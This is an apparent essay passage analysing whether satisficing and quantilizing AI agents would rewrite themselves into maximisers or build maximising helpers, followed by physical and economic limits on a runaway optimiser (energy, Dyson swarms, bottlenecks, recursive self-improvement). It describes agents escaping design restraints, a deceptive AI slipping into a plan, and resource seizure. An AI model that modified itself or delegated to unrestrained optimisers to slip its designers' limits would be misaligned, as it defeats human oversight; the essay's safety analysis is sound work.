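Another reader found a case in which staying a satisficer isn't good enough. Sally has a target of nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten.

As a satisficer, Sally will take the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected total before the toss is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will take the ten instead, and her expected total will be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target.

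The example assumes that she takes the first acceptable offer. If she tossed a coin to choose between the nine and the ten, she would average 8.75 and still fall short. She needs to always refuse the nine, but raising her target to ten would achieve that just as well as becoming a maximiser.

In this example, the target equals the highest average anyone can get from the game. If the last prize were 12, a maximiser would average 10, but Sally could reach 9 by promising herself to turn down the first prize one time in three. After a win she would average 9 × 2/3 + 12 × 1/3 = 10, and (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She would still have a reason to bind herself in advance, but only to do slightly better than her old rule.

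Sally also doesn't need to rewrite anything if she chooses a complete plan before the toss and sticks to it. Decision theorists call an agent that works this way updateless. Armstrong took this to mean that an updateless satisficer would behave like a maximiser in many situations, and might become one as a precaution if it wasn't sure it could work out all its plans in advance. His conclusion follows when only the best plan reaches the target. But when several plans reach it, the agent can keep using its original tie-breaker, as another reader noted.

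Sally's trouble comes from making her choices one at a time, and maximisers can have it too. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe an agent that must press a red or green button, loses its memory of the press, and must then press one again, knowing that this is its second try. It wins $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. At each press, if it expects its other self to press red, its best choice is red. It could win more by turning itself into an agent that chooses both presses together.

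Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless maximiser that picks its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that the environment rewards what an agent does and not how it thinks, which rules out much the same exception that Armstrong made. For maximisers that choose one action at a time, they need another assumption to exclude traps like the buttons, and they call their first version of it "bold and unjustifiable". So even the case for maximisers staying as they are depends on assumptions that may not hold.

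### What the argument leaves out

An agent with utility capped at nine paperclips has no reason to rewrite itself for the game show. It counts ten paperclips as nine, so it expects 8.5 whichever prize it takes. In other situations, it would strongly object to becoming a plain paperclip maximiser, which would give up a certain nine for a 90% chance of a million. It can resist the rewrite because it already maximises min(U, 9) instead of U.

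One reader thought this showed that Armstrong had modelled satisficers badly. In his view, anything that makes an agent satisfied belongs inside its utility function. Otherwise the agent is like a man who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes. Armstrong replied that they agreed on how each agent behaves and disagreed only about words.

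The comparison with the honest man doesn't quite fit Armstrong's agent, which doesn't prefer having more than nine paperclips but has no preference against becoming an agent that does.

An agent with several targets is a little harder to replace. If it needs nine paperclips and nine staples, a successor that turns all the wire into paperclips is useless to it. Armstrong suggested combining the targets by looking only at whichever measure has the smaller surplus. This isn't quite equivalent to meeting each target in expectation. A coin toss between twenty paperclips and twenty staples gives an expected ten of each, which meets both targets, but either outcome leaves the agent nine short on one of them. Having more targets narrows the choice of successors, but the agent could still become a maximiser of some combination of them.

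### Approving a design and rejecting the alternatives

Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building another agent that decides as it does, and reflectively stable if it would build only such agents. A satisficer is reflectively consistent, because it expects a satisficing successor to meet its target. But it may also expect a maximising successor to meet the target, so it isn't reflectively stable.

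A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, ordinarily builds only other paperclip maximisers, because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Reflective stability means only that an agent is likely to stay as it is, whether good or bad, so it is no sign that the agent is safe.

The asymmetry comes from the difference between > and ≥. A maximiser chooses plan p over plan q if p has the higher expected utility. A satisficer scores a plan 1 if its expected utility reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't, so p scores at least as high as q. The satisficer could therefore make any choice the maximiser makes. But a satisficer may also take nine paperclips when it could have had twenty, which a maximiser wouldn't do.

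A permissive rule can also allow successors that are worse than the original. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent that accepts any action whose expected value is within ε of the best. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future utility by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gets a utility of 1 at every step has a total discounted utility of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

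Suppose ε is 0.1, so the agent tolerates a loss of 1%, and a possible successor works perfectly for 44 steps and is useless afterwards. At the start, everything after step 44 is worth only 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, so the agent may accept this successor. In general, the loss at step t can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially until it equals all the value still ahead. If the agent couldn't rewrite itself, it would apply its tolerance afresh at every step and never lose more than 0.1 from the value still ahead. A perfect maximiser, with ε = 0, would reject the successor.

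This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will decay. They assume the agent can rewrite itself freely, nobody corrects it, and its utility function neither rewards nor punishes rewriting. The loss matters only to someone who cares more about the later steps than the agent does, as designers often would if they had added the discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

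### Maximising helpers

An agent that can't edit its own code may still be able to write another program, so locking its code doesn't solve the problem. Commenters on Armstrong's post thought this was the more realistic danger. A satisficer might build a "minion" that gathers as many resources as it can, and the minion might carry on after the satisficer had reached its target and stopped. The minion needn't be a maximiser, because a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself could do enormous damage without comparing plans.

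Arbital makes a similar point about defining mild optimisation as getting a job done without unreasonable effort. A sufficiently clever person who wants to avoid effort will at some point build an AI to do the work, and the AI may expend vast effort even if building it took little. Rewarding an agent for doing little therefore gives it a reason to delegate.

The extra optimisation can also happen in much smaller steps. An agent that has listed a hundred possible schedules can pick an acceptable one at random or sort the list and take the best, and either option takes about one line of code. A satisficer has no reason to avoid taking the best, and a complicated plan may contain thousands of such choices.

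### Agents with an upper limit

A satisficer can become a maximiser because nothing is too good for it. Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, describes agents that do have an upper limit. One of them wants its expected total to lie strictly between 4 and 6, and has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent will then choose between the other two. If it decides in advance what to take from each pair, it has eight possible policies:

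| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |

Only the two policies with an expected total of 5 are acceptable, and both are circular. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. The other six policies follow a consistent ranking of the actions, as a maximiser would, and all have expected totals outside the band. The agent could also pick at random from whichever pair it gets, which again averages 5. A maximiser would accept random picking only if it were indifferent between the actions, and then it would accept all eight policies.

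This agent would therefore refuse to become a maximiser, and it doesn't need to rewrite itself. It can wait to see which action disappears, take the 5 if it is available, and otherwise toss a coin to choose between 0 and 10. Its expected total is then 5 in every case.

The agent was lucky with those numbers, though. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. The circular policies still average 5, and the consistent ones still miss the band. But if the agent waits and is left with 0 and 4, it can't enter the band, because no choice or mixture of the two gets above 4. Since it treats all misses alike, it may well take the 0. If it does, its average over all three cases is below (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4, even if it stays inside the band in the other two. Before the draw, it would therefore want to commit to something else, such as one of the circular policies.

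If this agent can't rewrite itself before it learns which action is which, it may prefer to destroy that information, so that it will have to choose at random later. In the comments, Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" and expected it would usually turn into something else entirely. An upper limit on the expected total can stop an agent from becoming a maximiser, but it doesn't make the agent keep its current rule.

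The limit also doesn't rule out extreme plans, because this agent, like one with an aspiration set, can mix a drastic plan with doing nothing. If building a maximising helper gives an expected total of 10 and doing nothing gives 0, the agent could toss a coin to decide whether to build the helper, for an expected total of 5. One reader suggested adding a limit on the variance, which would rule out the coin toss. But the agent could still build the helper, let it make ten paperclips and throw five away, which gives a total of 5 with no variance.

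### Why a quantilizer is less exposed

A quantilizer limits the probability of rewriting itself as a maximiser, as it does for any other action, even if its utility function ranks that action first. Arbital presents this as the main idea to take from the design. Unlike a quantilizer, a satisficer may be indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximiser or building a stronger optimiser.

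However, an agent that rewrites itself once has no need to do it again. If a quantilizer makes 10,000 separate decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a rewrite, it has about a 63% chance of rewriting itself at least once.

The protection also assumes that strong optimisers are rare in the base distribution. People can't edit their own brains, so a model of human behaviour will seldom produce plans that involve self-rewriting, but people often delegate. An engineer who needs cheap delivery routes will often run a program that searches for the cheapest. If 30% of the plans in the base distribution use such a program, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can choose such a plan every time. This is harmless for delivery routes, but it would be less so if the people in the base distribution routinely handed hard problems to powerful AI systems.

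*Quantilizers and Generative Models* examines one natural source for a base distribution, a language model asked to write as a good person explaining how to do the task. The more answers we draw before keeping the best, the further we move from what a typical good person would write. We might get a plan from a biologist more brilliant than any now alive, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. The deceptive AI would be a maximising helper that had written itself into the plan. The post concludes that quantilizing increases danger as well as ability. A reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of optimiser, not safer than the language model itself. That seems right, but the designer still needs a base distribution in which dangerous helpers are very rare.

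A quantilizer would be more secure if it preferred to remain one, rather than merely being unlikely to choose to change. It might have that preference if it judged plans by their worst-case outcomes. Arbital notes that quantilizing is equivalent to maximising against an adversary who can make some outcomes very bad, as long as typical behaviour stays tolerable. Suppose four actions have measured utilities of 10, 9, 2 and 1, and the base distribution gives each a probability of 25%. The adversary can add hidden harm to any of them, provided that the harm averages no more than 1 under the base distribution.

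A maximiser always takes the first action. The adversary can attach a harm of 4 to that action, since 4 × 25% = 1, which leaves the maximiser with 6. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes the first or second action with equal probability. It averages 9.5, and the adversary can reduce this by at most 2, to 7.5. An agent that judges by the worst case would therefore want to keep choosing randomly and would refuse to become a maximiser of measured utility.

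*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* generalises this kind of worst-case reasoning, and claims that it makes reflectively stable quantilizers possible, meaning that however smart such an agent gets, it won't want to remove its own randomisation. This is the most promising answer to Armstrong's argument, because it gives the agent a reason not to become a maximiser. But the answer works only while the agent assumes there may be hidden harm. In the example, if the agent became sure there was none, maximising would give it 10 and quantilizing only 9.5.

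### Telling a tool from a helper

How much Armstrong's argument matters in practice depends partly on how much effort delegation takes. Suppose a satisficer breaks ties by choosing the acceptable plan that takes it the least effort. It will do an ordinary job itself if delegating would mean spending months building and checking a stronger optimiser, but it will delegate nearly everything if one is already running and takes requests. Counting the helper's effort as well as the agent's own would remove much of the incentive to delegate, provided that somebody can measure what the helper does.

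The other uncertainty is whether a design can forbid dangerous helpers and still allow ordinary tools. Arbital's example is a thermostat, which does some optimising because it pushes part of the world towards a chosen temperature. A ban on building anything that optimises would forbid thermostats, route planners and most useful software, while a ban on building only complete AI agents would still allow everything between those tools and a complete agent. A designer could allow only fixed, well-understood programs that definitely don't maximise, but Arbital's version of this restriction allows nothing much more complex than a pocket calculator.

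Arbital suggests a rule based on how hard a created program optimises. A mild agent could build another AI as long as that AI was equally mild, and the optimising done by anything the agent created, even by accident, would count against the agent's own limit. Applying this rule requires a measure of how hard a program optimises that the agent can calculate before switching the program on. The measure must give a thermostat a low score and a resource-gathering minion a high one.

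## How much room physics leaves an optimiser

An agent that escapes all its designers' restraints still needs energy, materials and time. The house seller's threshold rose when searching cost less, and physics limits how far the resources needed for searching, thinking and building can fall. Whether these limits protect anyone depends on how far each lies beyond present practice, and on whether an agent that reaches one has to stop or only slows down.

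### The cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer found in 1961 that a logical operation in a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat only if it loses information. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that this corrected von Neumann's guess, made in the 1950s, that every logical operation must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperatures into energies, and T is the computer's temperature in kelvins.

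Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so the original value can't be worked out from the result, as it could if the bit had only been flipped. The memory could have been in either of two states and is now in one, so its entropy (Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states) has fallen by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K, a warm room, that is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

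A colder computer has a lower minimum energy use, a hundred times lower at 3 K than at 300 K. On Earth this doesn't help, because even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, which cancels the saving. It would help a computer in deep space, which could radiate its heat directly into very cold surroundings.

A computer can also avoid erasing. Lloyd describes a gate that takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the logical AND of the other two. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be built entirely from reversible steps like this one. Leftover bits pile up, but the machine can copy out its answer and run backwards to clear them. In the simplest version, this roughly doubles the number of steps and takes enough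 memory to hold every intermediate step. So physics sets no minimum like Landauer's for computation that discards no information.

### Chips in 2026

NVIDIA gives a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin processors a peak speed of 2 × 10^21 operations per second in the 4-bit arithmetic that such chips use to run AI models. That is 2 × 10^13 operations per joule, so each operation takes about 17 million times as much energy as the minimum for erasing one bit.

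One operation erases more than one bit, though. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 4-bit multiplication has to switch at least 30 transistors. If each switch erased one bit at Landauer's minimum, a chip could do about 10^19 operations per joule, roughly 600,000 times the figure from NVIDIA's site.

Ho and colleagues put the ceiling for conventional (CMOS) chips much lower, at 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. Holding a bit reliably at room temperature probably takes ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum, a working chip needs a lot of control circuitry, and charging the wires between transistors takes energy. The estimate is very uncertain. From the transistors alone, the ceiling could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18. The estimate also leaves out reversible designs, which would need substantially different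 hardware.

The central estimate is about 235 times NVIDIA's figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the ceiling in about 16 years. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) expected an older, faster trend, in which efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, to reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. The ceiling is therefore fairly close for a physical limit, but chips can still improve a lot before reaching it. Even at the ceiling, an agent could compute more by using more energy.

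### The fastest possible computer

Physics also limits how fast matter can process information. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann proposed a maximum of about 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram of matter, which he calculated by dividing its energy, mc², by Planck's constant. Lloyd reports that critics found errors in arguments of this kind, including a misreading of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but he reaches a similar number with a sounder argument.

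To carry out a logical operation, a physical system has to move to a state that is fully distinguishable from its current one. Quantum mechanics implies that this takes a system with average energy E at least a time πħ/2E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Splitting the energy among many gates doesn't help, since each gate then runs more slowly and the total stays the same. One kilogram has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

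This limit is 3 × 10^29 times what NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site performs. To reach it, a computer would have to use all of its energy for logic, including the energy in its mass, which no ordinary computer can use. Lloyd points out that some small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the energy in their gates allows, so the formula describes real devices. But the limit is too high to matter as a restraint on an AI.

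### When growth in energy use runs out

The world's energy supply grew 1.7% in a year to pass 600 exajoules in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. Averaged over the year, that is about 1.9 × 10^13 watts.

In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy asks how long such growth could last at 2.3% a year, a rate that multiplies energy use by ten every century. The table repeats his calculation starting from the 2025 figure, at both his growth rate and the actual rate for 2025. It includes two levels of warming from waste heat. The last column starts from a 1-gigawatt data centre, about as large as any now running.

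| Milestone | Power (watts) | Years at 2.3% | Years at 1.7% | Doublings from 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use in 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6 K | 1.0 × 10^16 | 280 | 370 | 23 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 42 K | 8.8 × 10^16 | 370 | 500 | 26 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 400 | 540 | 27 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1,350 | 1,820 | 58 |

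Murphy gives 1,300 years for the last row. On his blog, Do the Math, he had earlier started from 12 terawatts (1.2 × 10^13 watts) and got 400 and 1,350 years. The starting point hardly matters, because a tenfold error in it shifts each date by a century. The growth rate matters much more, and it need not stay constant. Murphy says he isn't making a prediction, and he expects energy use to stop growing long before it reaches these levels.

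The last column makes the early rows look closer than they are. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Fourteen doublings at that pace would take about 12 years, after which one site would use as much energy as all of humanity does now. Thermodynamics allows this, but it won't happen that quickly because the power stations would have to be built first.

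### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, it now comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 for the warming effect of greenhouse gases, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the average sunlight that Earth absorbs in the same units, their model gives a warming of

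288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

kelvins, where 288 K is the present average temperature.

Balbi and Lingam take 6 K of warming as enough to threaten a global collapse of biodiversity. At 42 K of warming, the atmosphere becomes so moist that the planet may lose much of its water to space. With these thresholds, energy use growing at 1% a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of its industrial growth.

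The table assumes that all the energy comes from sources such as nuclear fusion, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. In an ideal case, the extra heat is about 30% of the power they collect. Economies can also grow faster than their energy use. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, find that across plausible assumptions about productivity and population, waste heat either never constrains growth in their model or does so within a few hundred years.

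Machines can tolerate more waste heat than people can. A warming of 42 K would bring the average surface temperature to 57 °C, and Ho and colleagues give the operating range of modern chips as roughly 0 to 100 °C. An AI that had no use for a living planet could go on well past the point where everyone else was in serious trouble, and then move its equipment into space, where the heat wouldn't warm the Earth.

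### Taking Mercury apart

To collect most of the Sun's output, an agent would need to surround the Sun with mirrors and solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson swarm. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate how long this might take using material from Mercury. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet, and assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and a tenth of that power lifts material into space. They also assume that half the material is suitable, and that turning it into new collectors in the right orbits takes five years. The new collectors send power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging.

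On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in less than an hour and a half. Energy is therefore scarce only at the beginning, and the five-year delay accounts for much of the project's length. If the delay were fifty years, the project would take a few centuries.

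The calculation assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that any task people can perform can be automated. Armstrong and Sandberg infer that machines could copy themselves and build factories without help. No such machine exists, and if some step always needs a human or a rare material, the exponential growth stops there. They expect the technology at some point in the next few millennia, which doesn't imply that an AI could do this soon, but the delay wouldn't deter a patient agent.

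### Signals and other galaxies

The speed of light limits communication even inside a computer. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of NVIDIA's H100, an older chip. A signal would take more than six minutes to cross a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A very large optimiser would therefore have to let its parts make most decisions on their own, and it would need some way to make distant copies keep its goals.

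This makes expansion harder to control but does little to stop it. Armstrong and Sandberg design a probe that flies to another galaxy, brakes with a rocket and starts copying itself. They estimate its payload at 30 grams, including the artificial intelligence, based on acorns and other natural replicators. Probes with fusion rockets could leave at 80% of the speed of light and reach 760 million galaxies. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes and needs 9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy. Sending two to each galaxy allows for collisions with dust. If a swarm of solar collectors captures a third of the Sun's output and the launchers are 50% efficient, the swarm collects enough energy to send them all in six hours.

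The launch is so quick mostly because the payload is only 30 grams. With the 500-tonne payload of an earlier, more cautious design for a self-copying probe, the same launch takes 11,400 years. That is still short compared with the journey, which takes millions of years even to the nearest large galaxies. So even with the heavier payload, a civilisation able to build the probes would still have the resources to send them.

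However, no agent can get more than a finite amount of matter, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate and galaxies far enough away recede too fast for anything to catch them. Probes at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, and probes at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion.

The distances also make these resources worth less to most agents. An agent that discounts results by 1% for each year of delay would give practically no weight to anything in another galaxy, as would an agent with a deadline. The resources should tempt only an agent that cares equally about all future times and whose utility keeps rising with more matter, or one that wants a little more certainty of achieving a smaller goal and has no better use for the effort.

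### Forecasting a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is d and it grows at a rate r, it is about d × e^(rt) after a time t. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance D, which happens at

t = ln(D/d)/r.

Measuring ten times as accurately divides d by ten and adds ln(10)/r to this time, however good the measurements already were.

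Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision then extends the forecast by 6.6 days, and a millionfold improvement extends it by 40. To forecast the temperature on a given day next year to within one degree, an agent would need to know today's conditions to within about 10^-55 degrees. No instrument or superintelligence could achieve that precision. In tasks like this, more thinking soon brings almost no improvement.

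But agents rarely need a long forecast to get what they want. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting next month's weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Farmers can't forecast the day of a hailstorm, but they can buy insurance. Some features of a chaotic system are easy to predict even when its details aren't. For example, July in Madrid will be hot. An agent with enough power can also act on the system itself, or choose plans that work however the system behaves. Chaos limits prediction far more than it limits control, and it handicaps people trying to stop an AI as much as it handicaps the AI.

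### Problems too hard to solve exactly

Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest round trip through sixty towns. There are about 7 × 10^79 possible trips. If checking each one erased a single bit at Landauer's minimum energy, the Sun's whole output for a year would be enough to check only 4 × 10^54 of them. Cleverer methods avoid checking every trip. But the problem is NP-hard, which means that any method that solved every case in a time growing only as a fixed power of the number of towns would also solve a huge range of other problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

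That result concerns finding the exact best answer in the worst case, and a good answer can still be easy to find. A computer can quickly find the shortest network of roads connecting all the towns by always adding the shortest road that joins two unconnected groups. This network can't be longer than the best round trip, because the round trip with one leg removed also connects all the towns. Driving along every road in the network once in each direction therefore visits every town and covers at most twice the length of the best trip. Skipping towns already visited shortens the drive, and in practice simple improvements usually bring it much closer to the best length.

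Chess shows the same gap between finding the best move and finding a good one. Simon's 10^24 variations covered 16 moves, so each further move multiplies the number by about 30. At one erasure per variation, a year of the Sun's output would power a search of only 36 moves. Yet programs on ordinary computers beat the best human players, because they examine promising lines and stop at an estimate of who is ahead.

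Some problems have no easy approximation. The argument about roads fails if a direct route can be longer than a detour. In that case, no fast method can guarantee a trip within any fixed multiple of the shortest length, unless P = NP. Cryptographers choose problems in which nearly every case is hard and a nearly correct answer is useless. A computer needs 2^255 attempts on average to guess a 256-bit secret key. At one bit erasure each, those attempts would use more energy than the Sun emits in 10^22 years. A quantum computer would need about 2^128 steps, which is still infeasible, so an optimiser that wanted to read an encrypted message would do better to bribe the person who holds the key.

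The usual weakness of hardness as a protection is that it applies to only one way of reaching a goal, and an agent with a broad choice of means can look for another. Hardness can still be a real barrier if every way of reaching the goal requires solving the same hard problem.

### How little an optimiser needs

Much of this supports the view that the resources needed to make a choice limit every optimiser. AIXI and the exhaustive chess player cannot be built, whatever engineers do. Returns to thinking also fall steeply in some tasks. If each tenfold increase in computing extends a forecast by only a week, an agent with other uses for its energy should stop early, and it will look much like a satisficer.

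However, an agent can do serious harm with far less than physics allows. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and humans invented nuclear weapons. All eight billion human brains use about 160 gigawatts, less than 1% of the energy humanity uses. If machines ever did the same thinking as efficiently, they could match everyone's combined brainpower without coming near any limit in the table. Physics doesn't rule out such machines, since brains already think this efficiently. But nobody knows how to build them, and present AI systems may need much more energy for the same work.

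A lorry still arrives if its route is 5% longer than the best one, and a plan to seize a power station can work without being the best such plan. Physical limits would protect people only if an agent had to be nearly perfect to be dangerous. If anything outside an AI's own design restrains it in the next few decades, it will probably be a limit it reaches much sooner than the physical ones, such as a shortage of power stations or the cost of capital.

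## Whether scarcity and competition restrain maximisers

A shortage of electricity or capital restrains an optimiser most when the optimiser has no substitute for it. Economists call such an input a bottleneck, and some expect bottlenecks to keep the effects of AI modest for decades. But if markets reward maximising, competition may drive out a firm or an AI system that settles for less, however carefully it was designed.

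### One slow step

Suppose a laboratory spends half its time analysing data and half running experiments, and every result needs both. If it now analyses A times as fast and experiments B times as fast, its output compared with before is

Y = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B).

The denominator is the time one result now takes. At the start, A, B and Y are all 1. If software makes the analysis ten times as fast while the experiments stay the same, Y rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.82. Even infinitely fast analysis would raise Y only to 2, because the experiments would still take half as long as the whole job used to. If the experiments had taken a tenth of the original time, the limit would be 10.

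The ceiling also depends on how well one input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. For the laboratory it is 0.5. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives a general formula. If f is the unimproved work's share of costs and η is the elasticity, making everything else infinitely productive multiplies output by (1/f)^(η/(1 − η)). The table gives examples.

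| Share of costs left unimproved | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

There is no ceiling if the elasticity is 1 or more, but Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so doing all of its work with infinite productivity would raise total output by less than 1% at an elasticity of 0.3, and by about 2% at 0.5. They also consider machines doing half of all paid human work, or a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. Output would then rise by a little under 20% at 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple at 0.75.

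These numbers hold only if the rest of the work goes on unchanged. But in the laboratory, the people who used to analyse data now have nothing to do. If they retrain and double the speed of the experiments, output reaches 4 instead of 2.

### Slow steps in whole economies

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly often shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, and more of their spending goes to industries that improve slowly. The same effect appears in the laboratory. Once analysis is ten times as fast, it takes up only 9% of the time, so speeding it up further would save little.

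In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) combine Baumol's observation with automation. They suggest that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until people do almost none of them. The economy still grows at a steady rate, and workers receive about two thirds of all income because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

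Jones and Tonetti looked for this pattern in American data. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines on the old tasks would have achieved little by themselves. The estimate falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1. It also relies on ChatGPT's judgements of how many tasks machines took over each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and describe their paper as preliminary.

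Their forecasts vary even more. If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the model gives infinite income by about 2060. This explosion happens when machines take over the last tasks that need people. No real economy will reach infinite income, but the result shows that bottlenecks don't guarantee slow growth, even in a model built around them.

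### AI that helps to improve AI

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to fields from cancer treatment to software design. AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Research on AI itself is a special case, because each improvement could speed up the next.

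Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when AI progress would accelerate without extra staff or computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last and raises the effective amount of research by 15%. They estimate that training methods would eventually become about 15% more efficient, so the same computers could produce a model that scores roughly one point higher again. If one point raises research by less than 15%, each round of improvement adds less than the one before, and progress eventually stops unless staff or computers keep growing.

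The true figure has probably been lower so far. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the earlier model had given them no help, that would be a gain of 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

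An average over 16 points can understate recent gains, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, and faster engineers raise total research by less than their own speed-up because research also needs computers. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

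*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI progress, similar to the one epidemiologists use to judge whether an infection will spread. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. We might not notice when AI research crosses this threshold, because the number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more computers.

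Bottlenecks can also arise in training itself. If training needs two procedures and AI can improve only one of them, the other limits the overall gain, as in the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency and so can become at most twice as fast. They expect such limits to produce spurts of progress that then stall. AI could also become much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at everything else.

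Other possible bottlenecks include data, human judgement and computing power for experiments. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the paper's authors write that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Power and chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. If AI chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the trend mentioned in the last section, their total power consumption still grows about 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the largest data centres have grown. At this rate, consumption rises nearly fourteenfold in three years, and large power stations often take longer than that to plan and build.

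Local opposition can also slow construction. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and over three years developers have dropped projects worth $85 billion. But these cancellations don't show that the supply of computing has stopped growing.

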